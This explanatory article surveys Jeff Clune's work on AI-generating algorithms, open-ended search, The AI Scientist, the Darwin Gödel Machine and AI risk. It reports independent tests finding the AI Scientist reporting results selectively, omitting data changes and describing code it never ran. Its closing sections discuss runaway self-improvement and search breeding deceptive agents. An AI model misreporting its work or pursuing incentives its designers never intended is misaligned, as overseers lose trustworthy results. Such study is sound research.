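# Jeff Clune on AI-generating algorithms, open-endedness and extreme AI risk

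## AI-generating algorithms and open-ended search

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) who works on algorithms that invent their own problems and learn to solve them. He first studied philosophy, earning a bachelor's degree from Michigan in 1999 and a master's from Michigan State in 2005. He then took a doctorate in computer science at Michigan State, where he worked on digital evolution, the study of natural selection in populations of computer programs. At Cornell and the University of Wyoming he applied evolutionary methods to robots and neural networks. According to his curriculum vitae, he was a founding member of Uber AI Labs (2017–2019), led a research team at OpenAI (2020–2022), has been at UBC since 2021, and advised DeepMind from 2023 to 2025. It also lists him, since January 2026, as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company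 that is trying to build self-improving AI. At OpenAI he co-wrote Video PreTraining (2022), which trained an agent to play Minecraft from online video. His background in evolution best explains his central idea, which is that an algorithm could do something similar to evolution, which produced human intelligence without aiming at it, but with far less computation.

### The 2019 thesis

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune set out the idea of an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which itself learns how to produce general AI. By general AI he means AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. He contrasts this approach with the "manual path", on which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one paper at a time (a better memory, a better way to explore) and somebody eventually assembles them. An AI-GA would learn the building blocks instead. Clune argues that this requires three "pillars"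 to work: learned architectures, learned learning algorithms, and generated training environments.

Learning an architecture means letting an algorithm search for the wiring of a neural network. This was the most developed of the three in 2019, when a network found this way held the record on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

Meta-learning, or learning a learning algorithm, means training a system to get better at learning new tasks. The system learns a task in an inner loop, and an outer loop adjusts the system according to how well it learned. *Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) applies meta-learning to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite old skills with new ones. Its method, ANML, pairs an image classifier with a second network that damps some of the classifier's signals, depending on the image, which also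 limits which connections change. In each round, the classifier takes 20 learning steps on one type of handwritten character. The outer loop then measures its errors on that character and on 64 examples drawn at random from the whole training set, and adjusts both networks to reduce them. After 20,000 rounds, the system could learn 600 new character types in sequence, compared with 200 for the method it built on. People still designed the layout of the two networks.

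Clune thought generating training environments was the hardest and least studied of the three. His early example is the Generative Teaching Network, which produces training data for a second, "student" network. The student is trained on this data and tested on real examples, and its errors are propagated back through the whole learning process to improve the generator. On handwritten digits, the student learned four times faster from the generated images than from the real training images, although the generated images were unrecognisable to people. This generator was still aimed at one small test, and is far from one that can create whole worlds.

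Clune's argument that an AI-GA may arrive before a hand-built general AI has four premises:

- Learned systems replace hand-designed ones once data and computation suffice. In computer vision, researchers first programmed whole systems, then designed visual features by hand and let software learn to use them, and from about 2012 let software learn the features as well.
- The approach has worked once already, since Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm and it produced the human mind.
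- An AI-GA can make use of as much computation as becomes available, and the history of the field favours methods that do. Here Clune follows the computer scientist Richard Sutton.
- It avoids the job of combining dozens or hundreds of interacting parts, which might take a team on the scale of the Apollo programme.

Evolution shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that running one is practical. Clune acknowledged that evolution needed an "unfathomable" amount of computation. He bet that researchers could abstract its key ingredients and save many orders of magnitude, but had no measurement to support this. He thought, with "high uncertainty", that the AI-GA path was more likely to come first. He also expected the manual path to give better systems in the near to middle term, and granted that scarce computation favoured the manual path. He argued that even a 1 to 5 per cent chance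 of success would justify more investment than the AI-GA path was getting, though he warned in the same paper that it is the more dangerous of the two.

### How the argument has fared

Today's strongest systems were developed through large-scale training on human-made text, images and video. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which Clune co-authored, described modern AI as "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets". Human researchers, not automated search, produced the dominant architecture, the transformer. So two of the three pillars, learned architectures and generated environments, contributed little to these systems' capabilities. The third pillar, learned learning algorithms, is a more mixed case. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which resembles one kind of meta-learning that Clune described in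 2019. But this ability was a by-product of learning to predict text.

Two remarks in the 2019 paper suggest that Clune would say this counts little, if at all, against the thesis. He allowed that the manual path might turn out to need only a few building blocks, but wrote that if "everything is being learned from a few basic principles" the result would look more like an AI-GA, and that true unification would validate the approach. A transformer, a prediction objective and a great deal of computation come fairly close to that description. He also proposed that internet data could speed things up by letting an environment generator build tasks from real images, online videos and textbooks. This proposal fits language models less well than it first seems to, because in their basic training they learn directly from human data, not from tasks generated from it.

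The remark about a few building blocks also makes the thesis hard to refute. The thesis would have failed if an Apollo-sized team had succeeded first by combining hundreds of parts. But if a handful of simple parts is enough, the result counts in favor of AI-GAs even if people chose every part. Early success for hand-designed systems doesn't count against the thesis either, because Clune predicted it and gave no date by which AI-GAs should overtake them.

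The narrower claim, that searched architectures, learned learning algorithms and generated environments will outperform the ones people choose, can be tested, but the evidence is still inconclusive. The broader claim, that learning plus computation beats hand design, has held up very well, but Sutton made it too, so it does not distinguish the AI-GA path. Clune's premise about assembly has held up worst. He considered the need to combine hundreds of parts the manual path's heaviest handicap, but that path has so far progressed far without combining that many.

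Clune has kept the framework but changed its starting point. In 2019, an AI-GA was meant to bootstrap itself "from scratch". His recent systems, including The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine, start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. In April 2026 he gave a talk titled *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models*.

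### Search without a fixed goal

The other half of Clune's programme is open-endedness. Kenneth Stanley, his longtime collaborator, defines it in Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) as a search that branches through a space of possibilities and keeps producing interesting discoveries indefinitely, ideally more interesting ones the longer it runs. Clune gives examples to show that an algorithm can be an AI-GA without being open-ended, or the reverse. An AI-GA aimed at passing the Turing test would not be open-ended, because it would halt once it had produced a general AI. An algorithm that produced musical innovations forever would be open-ended but would never produce general AI.

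Clune nevertheless expects open-ended search to be the better way to build an AI-GA, because he thinks fixed goals fail when the aim is very ambitious. Selecting bacteria by IQ score could not produce human intelligence, for example, because every bacterium scores zero and the goal gives no signal. A fixed goal can also reward small improvements that lead further into a dead end. Microwave ovens came out of radar technology, but rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have led them to develop radar.

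Stories like these are chosen with hindsight and leave out the undirected research that led nowhere. Language models are also a major counterexample, because they became very capable by training on a fixed goal, predicting the next word. Clune's position is more moderate than the slogan, since he accepts that a fixed target can work when the learner is already close to the skill.

Quality-diversity algorithms still score solutions, but they keep the best one found of each of many kinds instead of a single winner. Stanley's team at Lila Sciences gives the example of searching for a restaurant in San Francisco. An ordinary search returns the highest-rated restaurant, while a quality-diversity search returns the highest-rated one at each price in each neighbourhood.

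The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses a performance measure and a few features of interest, then divides the range of each feature into steps, which gives a grid of cells. The algorithm fills some cells with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the solution there, and measures the copy's features and performance. The features determine the copy's cell. The algorithm stores the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the solution already there, and otherwise discards it. The grid is the archive, the stored collection from which new solutions come.

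In an example with invented numbers, a search looks for ways for a robot to walk and measures performance by speed in centimetres per second. The features are body height (crouched or upright) and the share of time that the feet touch the ground (little, half or most). The search starts with four random gaits. Two are crouched with the feet mostly down, at speeds 8 and 4. Another is crouched with the feet down half the time, at speed 5, and the last is upright with the feet mostly down, at speed 6. The gaits at 8 and 4 fall in the same cell, so the search keeps only the faster one.

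Now the algorithm mutates the upright gait. The copy lifts its feet more often and reaches 9. It lands in an empty cell, so the algorithm keeps it. A mutation of this new gait happens to bend the knees, which makes it a crouched gait, and it reaches 12. It replaces the crouched gait already in its cell, which reached only 5.

| | Feet down little | Feet down half the time | Feet down most of the time |
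|---|---|---|---|
| Crouched | empty | 5, then 12 | 8 |
| Upright | empty | 9 | 6 |

The fastest crouched gait therefore descends from an upright one. A search that only made small changes to the crouched gait at 5 might never have found it. Clune calls this goal switching, and it is the reason for keeping the slow upright gait at 6, which may still lead to something better. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for the cells than a separate search for each cell did. The empty cells may be physically impossible to fill, or the search may have missed them.

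In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues used such a map to help a damaged six-legged robot walk again. The map's features were the share of time each leg spends on the ground, divided into five levels per leg, which gives 15,625 cells. Simulation filled about 13,000 of them. After an injury, the robot tries the gait with the best predicted speed, measures the result, revises its predictions for similar gaits, and repeats until a measured speed reaches 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction. Across four kinds of damage, including one or two missing legs, the median recovery took about a minute and eight trials. The recovered gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, while a standard hand-designed gait reached 0.05 or less on the same damaged robot. A standard optimiser that searched the 36 raw gait parameters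 without the map found nothing that worked. The one-minute figure excludes the millions of simulated trials used to build the map beforehand.

Go-Explore applies the archive to video games. It stores the game states it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. When it could train in a deterministic simulator, it solved Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two Atari games notorious for rarely rewarding the player.

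### POET: generating the problems as well

MAP-Elites searches for solutions within one fixed world, and a fixed world limits what there is to learn. No amount of practice at Go, in Clune's example, will teach a system to write poetry. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the world change too. Their testbed is a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses, and the loop runs as follows:

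1. The run begins with one pair, a flat course and a neural network with random weights that controls the walker.
2. Each network trains on its own course.
3. When a network scores 200 or more, its course can have offspring. The algorithm copies the course and alters it at random, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground.
4. The algorithm tests a network on each new course and keeps the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. A lower score means that the course is too hard to learn from for now, and a higher one that it is too easy.
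5. At intervals the networks try out each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
6. When the number of active courses passes a limit, the oldest ones drop out.

Transfers between courses can unexpectedly help a walker on the course it came from. In one run, a walker learned to shuffle over flat ground on bent knees, which works but is slow. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand up and jump. After the upright walker transferred back to the flat course and trained further there, it scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker given the same amount of computation.

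Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained fresh networks on them directly with the same optimiser. A course counts as solved at a score of 230. On three courses, with gaps, rough ground and stumps, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The score was a misleading goal because a fall loses 100 points and standing still loses none, so the walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. A gradual curriculum aimed at each target course did better but fell short on the harder ones. With transfers switched off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

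The comparison favours POET, because the test courses were ones it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET is not guaranteed to reach any target chosen in advance. The run also could not have produced novelty forever, because it could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), the same group wrote that the original version still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

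### What counts as interesting

POET's score limits select courses for difficulty, not for whether they are worth learning. A large enough space of tasks contains endless variations that an agent could learn but nobody would care about, such as laying out the same silverware in slightly different positions. Researchers have tried to write formulas for novelty or interest, but search algorithms have tended to satisfy the formulas without producing what the researchers wanted. Zhang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2019, Clune had asked what an environment generator should be rewarded for and written that he did not have an answer.

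OMNI uses a foundation model to identify interesting tasks. Such a model is trained on a great deal of human writing about what is interesting or boring, so it may be able to distinguish the two well enough to be useful. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, with 90 boring ones (the same tasks with a number attached, like collecting seven pieces of wood) and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. One group of agents practised tasks at random. A second practised the tasks on which its success rate was changing fastest. A third did the same, but the algorithm used GPT-3 to pick out the interesting tasks and cut the practice weight of the others to a thousandth.

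| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent. The agents guided by GPT-3 learned more tasks of every kind, even though they spent little time on the boring ones. But the researchers had decided in advance what was interesting, and their main distinction, between a new task and a repeat with a different number, is easy to draw. The Crafter experiment shows that a model can recognise boring tasks of this kind. It did not test the harder skill of recognising a promising idea that nobody has had before.

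*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model is shown similar tasks that agents have already learned or failed, proposes a new one in words, and then writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. A model also compares each proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects uninteresting proposals. In one run with a small simulated robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and this check rejected one. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the system wrote an easier one with fewer obstacles. The code could in principle describe any world that a computer can simulate, but this version used a single physics simulator. It also trained a separate specialist for each task, with no test of whether skills carried over to other tasks.

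Faldor and colleagues also report that OMNI-EPIC kept producing new, interesting and learnable tasks for as long as they could afford to run it. They again used a foundation model to measure interestingness, so the same kind of model guided the search and evaluated its results. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what people would find interesting. Thomas Sheppard, a researcher on Stanley's team at Lila Sciences, thinks that truly transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough. Joel Lehman, who co-wrote POET and OMNI and now works on the same team, sees nothing that must prevent algorithms from achieving it. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and they propose correcting the model with new human judgements as often as necessary.

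## AI that does research and rewrites its own code

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of past attempts and uses a foundation model to propose the next one. Clune's more recent systems apply the same method to AI research. Discussions of such systems often fail to distinguish between AI that speeds up human researchers, AI that carries out a whole research project, and recursive self-improvement.

AI already speeds up human researchers. Schlak (2026), in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says AI writes more than 80 per cent of its code for AI systems, though its developers still have to check that code line by line. An AI that carries out a whole research project also chooses the question and writes up the answer, but the project leaves the system itself unchanged. In recursive self-improvement, an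 AI system improves itself, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. Schlak reports that AI can optimise small parts of its own software but cannot yet make a complete, improved copy of itself.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Clune built it with the Tokyo company Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford, and the first version came out in 2024. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, give the current account in *Nature*. In its original form, the system starts from a working piece of code that people supply, called a template, and then goes through four stages:

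1. **Idea.** A language model proposes variations on the ideas in a growing archive, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. **Experiment.** A coding assistant changes the template to run up to five experiments. If one crashes, the assistant reads the error message and tries again, up to four times. The system keeps notes on every result.
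3. **Paper.** The system fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches for literature to cite.
4. **Review.** An Automated Reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with real ones at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. On papers from 2025, too recent to have been in the model's training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66 per cent. Human reviewers also scored 66 per cent in a 2021 experiment at another conference. But the Automated Reviewer accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the human reviewers. A reviewer that accepts too many papers can still rank them correctly, so the finding that newer foundation models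 produce higher-scoring papers may well hold. But humans still need to judge whether any of the papers are good enough to publish.

### Version 2 and the workshop test

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the template. Version 2 starts from a broad theme, writes its own code, and explores a tree of experiments, whereas version 1 followed a single line of experiments. Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its plan, script, results and plots. The system marks a node as buggy if the script crashes or if a second model, which can read images, finds the plots unclear. It then expands several nodes at once. Sometimes it repairs a buggy node, and otherwise it improves the working node that a language model rates most promising. The search has four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of how much each component matters. The best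 node of one stage becomes the starting point of the next.

The team submitted three of version 2's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell below it. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-generated paper after review, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had rules for such work. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper otherwise. The workshop was less selective than the main conference, accepting 70 per cent of submissions compared with 32 per cent. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

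People also did much of the selecting. The system produced about forty ideas in two batches, the second after the team had changed the prompt to ask for more applied topics. The team picked three ideas, ran the pipeline several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set. Nobody edited the code, results or text. Recognising which result is worth publishing is part of a scientist's job, and here people did it. As Lu and colleagues point out, the system would still have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others and at a greater total cost. But because people selected the papers, one in three is not the system's success rate. Yamada and colleagues write that they only wanted to see whether it could produce at least one paper that passes review.

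The successful paper tested a way to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways. The method penalised large changes in the network's representation from one step to the next, but showed no significant benefit on made-up arithmetic problems. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. They also warned that readers might think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, when it applied to the input embeddings. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake in summarising it.

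*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the *Nature* article, calls this the first fully AI-generated paper to pass standard peer review. The *Nature* text drops the word "first". Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) note in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that other AI systems, with varying amounts of human help, also got papers through review in 2025, including one at the main conference of a leading language-research venue.

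### What independent tests found

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran version 1 on the problem of making recommendation software use less energy. The system proposed ten ideas and the researchers added two. It labelled all twelve as novel, although several were well known, including both of the researchers' own. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment should have compared four settings of a parameter but left it at 2 throughout. Another paper reported an energy saving because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use rose.

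Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate with a deadline, but they found it remarkable that each paper took about $6 and 3.5 hours of human work. They also gave the system's reviewer ten human-written papers, and it rejected nine, including four of the five that a conference had accepted. This early reviewer was far too strict, while the one in the *Nature* paper is too lenient. The test covered one dataset and one template, and it used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how the same pipeline would perform with a current model.

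The main flaw that Luo and colleagues found in version 2 is that the mechanism for choosing which experiments to report has access to their test scores. This flaw is in the design, so a better model would not by itself remove it. Luo and colleagues tested the system on a task they had invented so that no model could have met it in training, which was to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The system favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak, which is like running many trials and publishing the lucky one. It also sometimes generated its own data, or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning this in the paper. It did not train on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that it deliberately reported only flattering measures.

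Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such flaws. It was right 51 per cent of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74 per cent of the time when also given the logs and code. Workshop reviewers normally judge the finished paper, so passing peer review is weak evidence that the research was sound.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a rival system and gives examples of version 2 papers that describe software their code never ran. One paper described simulations with two standard particle-physics programs, but its code fitted a simple formula to data it had generated itself. The rival's makers stand to benefit from such findings, but anyone with the code can check them. In their own blind comparison, the two systems scored close together, at 52.0 and 48.2 out of 100.

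Lu and colleagues concede much of this in the *Nature* paper. They list naive ideas, wrong implementations, weak rigour and inaccurate citations among the common failures. They also admit that hallucination has been hard to eliminate, and that it is unclear whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. But they point out that the system's papers score higher when it runs on newer models or gets more computation, and that the length of tasks AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every seven months. These trends are convincing evidence that coding errors will decrease, but less convincing for selective reporting, because the rising scores come from the Automated Reviewer, which judges the paper and would miss much of what can be found in the logs.

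### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The AI Scientist does not get better at research by doing it. Clune hopes its successors will, and in UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) he describes communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on their own earlier ones. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, by Hu, Lu and Clune, was an early step towards systems that improve other systems. In it, a fixed agent writes new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced a system of the same name (DGM) in which the agents edit themselves.

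The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. That machine would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice for a system built on a language model. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. The DGM tries the change and measures the result instead:

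1. The archive starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.
2. The program draws a parent from the archive at random. Agents with high scores and few offspring have better odds.
3. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
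4. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it passes those.
6. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

An agent's weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working offspring. If neither has offspring, an agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 and one that solves a fifth of them has a weight of 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be drawn. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be drawn.

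Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in existing software, and Polyglot consists of smaller programming tasks in several languages. They compared the DGM with three reduced versions. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so no agent modified itself. The second had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. The third always built on the best agent so far.

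| | SWE-bench (% solved) | Polyglot (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Without self-modification | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Without the archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always from the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The archive made the biggest difference. Scores hardly changed without it, since one bad edit then handicaps all later ones. Self-modification contributed less. When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so self-modification accounts for 11 of the 30 points gained. On Polyglot, it accounts for 10 of 24. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version without self-modification, and some of the advantage may come from the extra spending.

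These scores come from tasks that also guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench reached 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, so much of its improvement was general. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent with the same model. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. With either of two other models, it beat the starting agent by little more than a percentage point, which suggests that its improvements mostly suited the model it had evolved with.

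The agents changed only the software around the language model. They learned, for example, to view selected lines of a file, to replace short passages in it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The language model, the benchmarks, and the outer loop that chooses parents and keeps the archive all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could retrain the model too, but they left this out because of the computation it needs. The DGM is recursive self-improvement in a narrow sense, since its agents improve the code that makes the next edit but not the language model that produces most of their reasoning.

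The DGM also assumes that an agent that gets better at the benchmark gets better at editing itself. This makes sense for coding, because editing itself is a coding task, but getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at programming. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues dropped this assumption. In the DGM, a fixed, hand-written procedure turned test results into instructions for the next edit. A hyperagent can rewrite both the part of itself that does the task and the part that makes the edits.

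On coding, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM. On predicting which papers a conference had accepted, they reached 0.71, while the original DGM stayed at 0. A DGM that people had adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59, which was not significantly different statistically from the hyperagents' score, so the benefit of hyperagents is that nobody had to adapt them by hand. The starting agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise from 0 to 0.71 exaggerates the progress.

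Some of what the hyperagents learned about improving themselves carried over to new tasks. Those that had evolved on paper review and robot training had developed a persistent memory and a way to track their performance. They produced much better graders of mathematics-olympiad solutions than the original agent, which made almost no progress in 50 rounds. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

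### Automated research on AI training

Recursive Superintelligence, the company that Clune co-founded, has pointed a similar loop at the training of AI models. Its system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result for luck and for specification gaming, and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported record results on three benchmarks in June:

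| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Error of a small language model after five minutes of training on one chip, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Efficiency of 235 low-level programs for graphics chips (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

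On NanoChat, Recursive's solution reaches a given quality about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best, which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents produced together. The speedrun gain is under 3 per cent, and the SOL-ExecBench result closes 18 per cent of the gap to the optimum. These results bear more directly on recursive self-improvement than a workshop paper does, because faster training helps to build the next model. Recursive chose the benchmarks partly because they give quick, clear scores with little noise, unlike many research questions.

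The company also ran the NanoChat task from a much weaker starting point, a basic language model with a standard training method. The system cut the error from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the previous best. Recursive acknowledges that this does not prove the system rediscovered public techniques independently, because the underlying models may already have learned many of them. The best solutions relied on a combination of many changes to the training recipe.

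Improving a recipe against a clear score is only one kind of research. The AI Scientist also had to propose its own questions, and its workshop papers fell short of main-conference standard. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents at Anthropic outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Too few problems have been tested to know which kinds of research an agent can do alone.

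### Clune's forecast and Yang's objections

In July 2026, Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five, according to Schlak. He thinks every obstacle has a solution that only needs refining, and he compares the field to image generation around 2016, a few years before its pictures became realistic. Crude results can improve quickly, as they did in image generation, but that doesn't mean the results in self-improving AI will.

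Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI when Schlak interviewed him in June, is more doubtful. He argues that self-improvement still depends on people to set goals and verify results. Today people decide which part of the code the AI should improve, whereas a system that truly improved itself would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks alone. Yang considers verification the real gap. An AI that cannot tell whether its latest change is any good may get stuck after the first round.

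Both of Yang's objections apply to the systems described here. People supplied the goal and the test in the DGM, *Hyperagents* and Recursive's experiments. The AI Scientist had more freedom to choose its own questions, but it mislabelled known ideas as new and reported results selectively. A system would overcome both objections if it set its own goal and judged correctly whether it had reached it. Clune forecasts a 50% chance that the field will build such a system by 2031.

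## Why open-ended AI may be harder to control

People would welcome a system that set its own goals only if they could accept those goals. In his 2019 paper, Clune listed several ways an AI-GA might turn out badly. Some apply to any powerful AI, but he thought four were specific to AI-GAs or more serious with them.

### The dangers Clune described in 2019

Clune worried most about a sudden jump in AI capability. An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in an intelligence greater than our own. Researchers might try one version after another with little result, then add a missing ingredient and set off open-ended progress with the same amount of computation as before. They might not realise what they had done until afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a large step without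 warning. No system built since then has made such a jump, but these systems are a weak test of the worry because a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's cannot change the language model its agents mostly rely on.

Clune also thought that the resulting AI's values were less likely to match human values, because someone who sets up a search has less control over the outcome than someone who builds each part. He worried most about competition. If researchers copied the struggle for survival on Earth, they might get an AI with vices such as violence and deception, because those traits help an agent win in such a simulated world. The researchers might not notice what their incentives encouraged. If competition were the faster route, or people merely believed it was, some organisations would have a reason to use it despite the risk. Clune's recent systems start from a foundation model rather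 than from scratch, so their agents' behaviour depends heavily on that model's training. This probably removes some of the danger, but the agents also inherit the model's faults.

People tend to understand a machine better when they have built it piece by piece, whereas an AI-GA would probably produce a very large black box. But Clune also wrote that ordinary neural networks are already very hard to understand, and that once they are larger, the extra opacity of an AI-GA may not matter. In his view, safety depends most on how well people understand an AI around the time it first becomes very powerful.

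Some of Clune's early work showed how little people understood even small networks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used MAP-Elites to evolve images that a network would label with high confidence. A network that recognised handwritten digits gave a median confidence of 99.99 per cent to images that look like static or abstract patterns to people. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs gave evolved patterns a median confidence of 88.11 per cent, about the same as for real photographs. Images evolved pixel by pixel reached only 21.59 per cent on the same network.

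The images also showed some of what the networks had learned. Many repeated one distinctive feature of an object, such as the red stitching of a baseball. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, which suggested that it relied more on parts than on overall shape. The networks are long obsolete, and the figures don't describe current models, but Clune's later safety work also uses a search to find out what a network can do.

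The fourth danger is that the simulated agents might suffer. Clune saw no good reason to believe that artificial agents could never feel pain or pleasure once they were complex enough. He asked the reader to imagine a simulation of a human brain and body, down to each subatomic particle, and thought it likely that the simulation would feel what the real person feels. Evolution caused a great deal of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, so an algorithm that imitates evolution might cause suffering too. Clune asked whether society should ban such algorithms, and how to weigh the agents' suffering against the benefits of general AI, but answered neither question. His thought experiment supports only the possibility of feeling in a perfect copy of a person. It gives little reason to worry about POET's two-legged walkers, and it doesn't help anyone recognise when worry would be justified.

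### What the designer wants and what the agents pursue

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, analysed the problem of values more closely. They distinguish three levels:

- The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which normally includes not causing harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

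In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is nearly the same as the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to the desired result. POET, for example, kept obstacle courses that were neither too hard nor too easy because its designers hoped capable walkers would emerge. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products.

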